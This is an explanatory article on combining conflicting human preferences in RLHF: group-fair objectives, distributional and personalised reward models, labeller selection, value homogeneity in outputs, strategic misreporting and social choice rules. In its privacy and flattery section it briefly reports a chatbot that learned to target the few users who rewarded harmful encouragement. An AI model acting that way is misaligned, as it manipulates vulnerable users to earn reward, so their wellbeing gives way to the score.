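maximise: the lowest of the groups' average rewards − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

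*MPO* (2025) relates this to training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Taking the lowest reward is the same as choosing the weights that make the sum as small as possible. In practice, training puts more weight on whichever group is currently doing worst.

Suppose 70% of people give a short answer a utility of 0.9 and a long one 0.2, while the other 30% give the short answer 0.1 and the long one 0.8. Always giving the short answer yields the highest average utility, 0.66, but leaves the smaller group with 0.1. MaxMin-RLHF with no KL penalty would give the short answer about 43% of the time. This would raise the smaller group's utility from 0.1 to 0.5 but lower the larger group's from 0.9 to 0.5, so the average would fall to 0.5.

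This calculation doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so the policy would be the same if the smaller group made up 1% of people. The main objection is that the method can therefore impose a large loss on almost everyone to give a few people a small gain. Suppose 99% of people give A a utility of 0.9 and B a utility of 0.4, while 1% give A 0.2 and B 0.3. The small group has lower utility than the large group with either answer, so the method always gives B, the answer the small group prefers. Compared with always giving A, this lowers utility by 0.5 for 99% of people and raises it by 0.1 for the other 1%.

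A developer can reduce this problem by setting a minimum instead. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that maximizes average utility while keeping protected groups above a chosen minimum. In the example, a minimum of 0.2 for the small group would allow the policy to give A every time. But someone has to choose the minimum, and setting it high brings back the same problem.

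Both approaches also need to compare utility between groups, which preference feedback doesn't support. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the group may no longer look like the worst off. A developer could set every group's average reward under the reference policy to zero, but this treats the groups as equally well served before training. The scale of rewards isn't comparable either, because a group that chooses less consistently gets smaller reward gaps even if its members care just as much.

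Another family of methods compares training losses instead of rewards. Brodkey and colleagues discuss Group Robust Preference Optimization, which gives extra weight to the group whose choices the policy fits worst. They point out that this controls only the largest loss, so a group with a smaller loss can still be far from its best achievable result. A group with noisy preferences could also keep the largest loss no matter how well the policy serves it.

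### Keeping the disagreement visible

An ordinary reward model may give the same score to an answer that everyone finds acceptable and one that half of people love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to tell such answers apart. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, with a probability for each. The chance that a labeller picks A over B is then the chance that a score drawn from A's range is higher than one drawn from B's. If both ranges follow normal curves,

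P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where m is the average score, s is the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. Training adjusts the averages and spreads to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A contested answer gets a wide spread because it sometimes beats excellent answers and sometimes loses to poor ones.

Suppose a user asks for something risky. Half the labellers judge by helpfulness and give a full answer a score of 4, while the other half judge by harm and give it −1. All of them give a polite refusal 1. The full answer has the higher average, 1.5, so a system that used only averages would choose it. A developer who has the whole range of scores can see the split and might send the question to people for review. They could also rank answers by a low score in the range, such as the 10th percentile, which would put the refusal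 first.

This is similar to penalising uncertain rewards, but here the spread comes from disagreement between people. Collecting more labels measures that disagreement more precisely but doesn't reduce it, whereas it may reduce disagreement between reward models trained on the same data. Like MaxMin-RLHF, a low-score rule also lets a small group with extreme views block an answer that everyone else wants.

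The spread of preferences isn't always recoverable from pooled choices. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly divided between strong opposing preferences, because each answer wins half the time in both cases. Asking each person twice would help, since indifferent people would contradict themselves about half the time, while people with strong preferences would rarely do so. They cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference.

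One method learns several reward models at once, fitting them so that the share of models preferring each answer matches the share of labellers who do, without knowing who the labellers are. Three reward models can reproduce a cycle that no single model can fit, in which most labellers prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The first model ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, so two of the three agree with the majority on each pair.

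A developer still has to decide what to do with the disagreement. The system could show the user several answers, write one that combines them, pick one at random, or let the user choose a reward model.

### One policy for overlapping groups

If a system knows which groups a person belongs to, it can give different groups different answers. This is easy when nobody belongs to more than one group, because a developer can train a policy for each group. But a 65-year-old coffee expert with children belongs to at least three, and the three policies might recommend different coffees. A developer could instead split people by every combination of traits, but ten yes-or-no traits would create up to 1,024 groups, many with hardly any data.

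Brodkey and colleagues solve this with groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), which needs only one comparison from each person. The algorithm keeps a policy and a weight for every group. When a person arrives, it blends the policies of that person's groups according to their weights and picks one answer from the blend and another at random. The person chooses the better answer, and the algorithm makes that answer more likely and the other less likely in the policy of each of the person's groups. It also raises the weights of groups whose policies would have done better than the blend. The final policy averages the blends from all the rounds.

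With enough data, no fixed policy can beat the learned one by much on average within any chosen group. NLHF has a similar guarantee for the population as a whole. The distortion limit 1/(4c) then applies to each group separately, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Knowing the groups doesn't improve the worst case if group membership is unrelated to what people want.

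Adding groups requires little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving a group's share of the population roughly doubles the comparisons required. The stated guarantee is also loose. With four options, six groups and the KL limit from Brodkey and colleagues' experiments, their formula requires about 190,000 comparisons to ensure with 95% confidence that no rival wins by more than 55% to 45% across the whole population. The same guarantee for a group containing 10% of people requires about 1.9 million.

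The method did much better than that in tests. In the coffee experiment described earlier, each training run used only about 3,000 simulated comparisons, and Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion on people left out of training. For a second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of reader and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows distortion for the worst-off group in each run, averaged over many runs.

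| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Options served at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Most of the improvement came from using the groups, since the same algorithm without them did little better than NLHF. GLHF also had the lowest distortion in each of the six coffee groups, so the worst-off group didn't gain at the others' expense. Adding some error to the simulated choices (β = 4) changed the coffee figures little; they were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

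The experiments covered much less than a real chatbot has to handle. Each had a single question with four or six possible answers, so the algorithm never had to generalise from one question to another. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, which probably made the groups more informative than a developer's first guess. The system also needs to know which groups people belong to when it answers them, which may mean asking their age, their gender or whether they have children.

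### Learning one person's preferences

Personalisation takes this further and treats each user as having their own utility. Few users will ever give enough comparisons to train a reward model from nothing, so most methods share what they learn between users. Halpern and colleagues describe one approach that gives each user their own weights on a common set of reward components:

r(user, y) = w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y) + …

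The components, such as brevity or technical depth, come from everyone's data. A new user starts with typical weights on these components, and each choice they make adjusts the weights.

A few choices can be enough to learn a user's preferences if people fall into recognisable types. Suppose 60% of users choose short answers 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose long answers 90% of the time. The chance that a new user is the second type rises from 40% to 86% after they choose one long answer, and to 98% after two. But if a user's tastes don't match any combination of the types, more choices will lead the system to a confident but wrong estimate of them.

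The 2026 heart-transplant study and the 2025 kidney study, described earlier, show that personal models can predict real people's choices. In the kidney study, personal models made fewer errors than a single model trained on everyone, though each participant had answered at least 180 questions and the two kinds of model differed in design. Both studies described each option with a few features, so the results may not carry over to long chatbot answers.

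*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites gains of 15–30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark introduced by Salemi and colleagues. LaMP tests whether a model can use examples from a person's history to tailor text to that person. The gains are useful evidence that a few examples help, but LaMP doesn't measure whether the person is better off.

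### The case for personal preferences

Gârbacea argues that a model trained on averaged preferences serves an average user who doesn't exist. Some people want a technical idea explained with formal notation and others want an analogy. Both preferences are reasonable, but a compromise may suit neither group. The problem grows as preferences vary in more ways. If 60% of people hold the majority view on each of three unrelated matters, such as length, formality and detail, only about 22% hold it on all three.

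People who differ from the majority would gain most from personalisation, and Gârbacea claims that nobody else would have to lose. This is plausible for matters of style, since giving one person a short answer doesn't make another person's answer worse. In response to the objection that current chatbots already satisfy most users, Gârbacea argues that satisfied users have usually never tried a version adapted to them, and that high average satisfaction can hide people who are badly served.

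The earlier example of the college-application chatbot supports this argument. A personalised chatbot could mention the Pell Grant to students who might qualify and leave it out for the rest. But it would need to know or infer how much money a student's family has.

### Data, privacy and flattery

The cost of running many personal models is probably the easiest objection to answer, because developers can store each user's differences from a shared model as a small set of extra parameters. Gârbacea cites a 2023 system that serves thousands of these sets on one graphics processor. Getting enough data about each user is harder. A new user has no history, and someone who asks about laundry every week reveals little about what they would want from medical advice. Preferences also change, so a system that adapts slowly may rely on outdated ones, but adapting quickly risks treating a passing mood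 as a lasting preference.

Privacy is a more serious concern because a personal reward model describes a person. Gârbacea notes that a system can infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from preferences that seem harmless. Deleting what users typed wouldn't be enough if the learned weights remained. Gârbacea therefore proposes that users be able to view, correct and delete their preference profiles, and that developers collect only the data they need.

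Flattery may be the hardest problem to solve. If a user tends to reward agreement, a reward model trained on that user's choices will learn to reward it too, and there are no other labellers to correct the bias. In the 2024 experiment on simulated user feedback described earlier, a chatbot learned to identify the 2% of users who would reward harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else well. Personal reward models would target users this way by design. A system that always satisfies someone's current preferences may also give them fewer reasons to reconsider those preferences.

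Gârbacea acknowledges these risks but considers them manageable, and argues that a uniform model also influences its users. A study cited in support found that heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. That is a good reason to worry about uniform models, but it doesn't show that the risks of personalisation can be controlled. The safeguards in the 2024 experiment worked only in some settings and sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

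### Choices that affect other people

Gârbacea's main safeguard is to limit what a system may personalise. Style, tone, length and difficulty can vary freely. Personalising answers on sensitive topics and questions of value would need extra protections, such as telling users how the system has adapted to them. Factual accuracy, safety information and anything that could harm others would stay the same for everyone.

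The boundary between style and content is unclear even for length, because a shorter answer has to leave something out. If a user always prefers brief instructions, the system might drop a warning that bleach can ruin a coloured shirt. A rule to keep safety information would cover that case, but the developer would still have to decide which warnings count as safety information.

Personalisation also can't help when people have to share one outcome. Two patients may each want the only available kidney, and a moderation system must either remove a post or leave it up for everyone. A company that uses one chatbot to screen job applicants can't apply a different standard for each manager without treating applicants unequally. Knowing each person's preferences perfectly would make these conflicts clearer, but somebody would still have to choose a rule for settling them.

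## Whose judgments are collected, and who sets the rule for combining them?

A rule for combining preferences can use only the judgments a developer has collected. In the projects that describe their labellers, a few dozen people often supplied most of the data, so choosing those people already largely determines whose preferences count.

### A few dozen contractors

*WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. Its data came from 56 contractors, and the five most active supplied about half of it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic relied on a core group of about 30 workers for its helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. About half of them came from the US workforce of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and these 15 or so people usually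 provided 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week.

Developers have also selected labellers whose judgments match their own. InstructGPT used 40 contractors, and *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI screened them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and which answers were better. About 75% were under 35 and 90% had a degree. Such screening catches careless workers, but on contested questions it also removes people who disagree with the developer.

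Outsiders know much less about recent labellers. *Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information for GPT-4 or the work that followed it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) lists data labour among the areas where most or all developers disclose little. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average overall score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, although the index also added new questions and companies.

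### Asking more people

Researchers have built public datasets to collect judgments from a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the US and UK populations. Participants talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice, some deliberately controversial, and rated up to four opening answers from 1 to 100. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

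The ranking of the models depended on who was asked. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Even the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others picked at random.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. Larger groups usually chose better, and a group drawn from one part of the population tended to choose worse for everyone else. In one US comparison, 100 white participants chose models that the whole population rated higher on average than those chosen by 100 representative participants. A developer who looked only at that average would have preferred the white panel, even though non-white people rated its choices lower.

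PRISM included only English speakers who worked on a crowdsourcing site, and it limited the models' answers to about 50 words. Later collections cover more languages. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several that record who the labellers were, including one on offensive language that spans 21 countries. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), three bilingual people from the relevant place rate each answer. But these raters don't necessarily represent the local population. For example, all the raters in the Hindi-language group were Hindu.

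The importance of demographics can also be overstated. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people judge each of a large set of everyday dilemmas, and found that age, gender and other recorded characteristics made little difference to how often people chose the action that expressed a given behavioral trait. Most participants lived in the US or the UK, so the result is weak evidence about differences between more distant countries. But it suggests that quotas by age and gender may miss much of the disagreement between individuals.

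### When all the answers share the same values

Even a more diverse group of labellers can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. Suppose a grieving user asks a chatbot for comfort. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the policy writes two secular answers, labellers can only choose between those, and the reward model learns nothing about how many wanted a religious answer.

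Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how common this is. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel advice, participants chose among answers written to express different values. The researchers scored these choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from security ("survival") to self-expression. They then scored the answers that 21 language models gave to the same requests.

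People in every country were spread widely across both scales. Nearly all of the models' English answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, in a range that included only 41% of people's scores. The models' answers leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional values.

Participants could also pick an ordinary answer from a Llama model, and the main analysis leaves those choices out, so the 41% doesn't measure how many people are satisfied. The study first appeared in July 2025, so newer models may score differently.

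The finding matters for data collection because developers usually get their candidate answers by sampling from a model several times. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled this way included at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. In simulated training, where an AI judge labelled pairs of answers according to one chosen value, fine-tuning on the usual samples barely moved a model toward that value. When the model was fine-tuned on the more varied answers instead, it beat the original in about 70–90% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries.

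### How training narrows what a model offers

Preference training can itself reduce the range of views in the output, because strong optimisation turns a moderate majority among labellers into near-certainty. If 60% of labellers prefer one side, a policy that started from an even split and was trained with λ = 0.1 would give that side 98% of the time.

A narrow default might do little harm if users could easily ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users still can after post-training. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one putting personal choice first and the other the group. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then asked the models new questions with and without an instruction to take a particular side.

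When the models learned by imitation, they soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. More surprisingly, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. RLHF and DPO had both effects too, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even worse at taking the other side.

Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. Most occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the side they had been asked to take. Training them only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to keep a preferred default without making the model less adaptable.

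These models were deliberately trained toward one side of one issue, and Dierking and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to describe released products, whose training mixes many goals. They also propose a way to prevent the narrowing. Someone has to choose how often each perspective should appear, for example 60/40. The developer sets that target, and training raises the reward while keeping the policy close to it. The policy would still learn to write better answers for each side, but the majority's side wouldn't displace the other.

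### Why a labeller might exaggerate

People who know how a developer will use their feedback may have a reason to misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers, in which the developer fits a separate reward model to each labeller and picks the answer with the highest total reward.

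Suppose answer A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for friendliness, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for friendliness. The first labeller cares only about detail, and the second only about friendliness.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller's true utility | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second labeller's true utility | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First labeller's reported utility | 0 | 0.75 |
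| Total with the false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, A wins. But the first labeller can make B win by pretending to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, choosing the less friendly of any two equally detailed answers. The first labeller then gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.50, and neither the developer nor the second labeller can see that anything is wrong. MaxMin-RLHF, which protects whoever is worst off, can be manipulated in the same way. With more labellers, a single dishonest one can, in the worst case, destroy almost all of the achievable utility.

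This result describes incentives but doesn't show how often people act on them. A contractor who is paid by the hour and never sees the finished model has little reason to do so. A company or political campaign that organises thousands of users to rate a chatbot's answers would have a much stronger reason.

### What it costs to reward honesty

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average utility. Their proof uses a 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, by which a strategyproof voting rule with three or more options must either let one fixed person decide or always choose between the same two options. Strategyproof rules that involve chance can only mix these two kinds.

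Suppose ten people each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total value of 9.9, but a rule that follows one person's ranking picks that person's favourite, which gives a total of about 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It fits a reward model to each labeller and takes the median of their weights on each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. If three people give detail weights of −1, 0.2 and 0.5, the median is 0.2. If the third person instead claims a weight of 50, the median stays the same, while the average rises from −0.1 to 16.4. The guarantee assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently. Because the developer has to estimate the weights, labellers still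 have a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each person labels more pairs.

They conclude that the method approaches the best average utility as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. This seems to hold only if people's weights are balanced around the average. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median approaches 0.1 as more people are added, while the average approaches −0.34. The method would then favour a feature that does more harm than good. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration because the median doesn't depend on how far people's weights are from the middle, but this also means that the strength of sincere preferences isn't counted.

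Another strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and does what that person wants. No one gains by lying, because a report matters only when its author is drawn, and a truthful report then gets that person what they want. In the two-labeller example, A and B would each be drawn half the time, for an average total of 0.875 instead of 1.00. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that developers don't need to run the lottery when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A single policy that varies its answers can then give everyone the same expected utility as the lottery would, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

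The share of utility this rule can lose has no limit in the worst case, when most people weakly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the actual loss from real choices, counting utility as the gain over picking between two options at random.

| Choices | Share of the best possible gain lost |
|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 26.0% |
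| Where a charity should send donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare (Moral Machine) | 41.8% |

The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. These figures depend on utilities fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes people who answer more consistently appear to care more.

### Who already has the deciding vote?

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF can act like a lottery over labellers. Suppose the policy gives each answer as often as the learned reward predicts labellers would choose it, and users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the training data. People then get the same average utility as if the system answered each question by drawing a labeller and copying their choice. Each labeller's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels. In a project like WebGPT, five contractors would decide about half the questions.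 Stronger optimisation breaks this equivalence and can bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

Five people had that much influence because of who was available and how fast they worked, not because anyone at OpenAI voted to give it to them. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) similarly point out that a training loss acts as a rule for combining preferences, such as the Borda rule, whether or not its designers think of it as one.

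Developers make other choices deliberately, through their instructions to labellers. OpenAI revised its instructions for InstructGPT throughout the project. Some companies also publish specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Outsiders can check these published rules and object to them, which they can't do with a reward model. Publishing the rules doesn't resolve disagreement, however. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself the result of combining people's views about principles, and that someone must still decide what to do when two principles conflict.

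A few projects have sought input from the public. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on a constitution drafted with input from about 1,000 Americans. The food charity in the table collected comparisons from 19 people with different stakes in its work. PRISM's participants also wrote their own instructions for an AI system and rated how much various qualities mattered. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided over whether a model should reflect their values, and the average rating for that was 54.

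People in a public process could therefore agree fairly easily on a rule such as "be accurate", but such rules are the part of a specification that least needs a public process. The importance people gave a quality in the survey was also only weakly related to how much it mattered when they later chose between answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations or the design of the task could explain this. Still, training on a public's stated principles may produce a different model from training on the same public's choices.

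### Should social choice theory decide?

Vincent Conitzer and others argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the same case and cite their paper. They argue that developers can't avoid choosing a rule for combining judgments, because even treating disagreement as noise results in one, usually one they haven't examined. Social choice theorists have spent decades working out which properties each rule has and which properties can't be combined, so developers could make an informed choice.

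This is persuasive within limits. The theory can show that a rule rewards exaggeration or ignores strong preferences, but it can't determine who should vote, on which questions, or which of two incompatible properties matters more. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and limits in their method give power to whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be.

A deeper objection is that some questions shouldn't be settled by adding up preferences. If most labellers enjoyed answers that revealed a private person's medical history, their votes wouldn't make it acceptable. A developer can build in some protection by requiring that no one's utility fall below a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this and find that it lowers average utility, mainly because of a small number of people whose floors are hard to meet. But a floor only protects people whose preferences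 are in the data, and the person whose history was revealed may never have labelled anything. Even for the people it covers, a floor protects overall utility rather than any particular right.

Combining judgments raises a different problem when a question calls for expertise, because the safe dose of a painkiller doesn't depend on how many people prefer the answer that states it. Kirk and colleagues add that people may want things that are bad for them, such as the humanlike chatbots that participants prefer despite evidence of harm. They also ask whether everyone's judgment about what is harmful should count equally, since some people know more about a given harm than others. Most voting rules can give experts or affected groups more weight, but the reasons for doing so have to come from outside the votes.

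Comparisons collected from one person at a time also leave out deliberation. Two people who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss euthanasia might change their minds after hearing each other's reasons, or find an answer both could accept that neither had been shown. Kirk and colleagues note that groups who deliberate may reach different results from people asked separately. They describe even their own project as a thin form of participation, because the people whose feedback makes these systems work rarely share the profits and have no assurance that developers will act on what they say.
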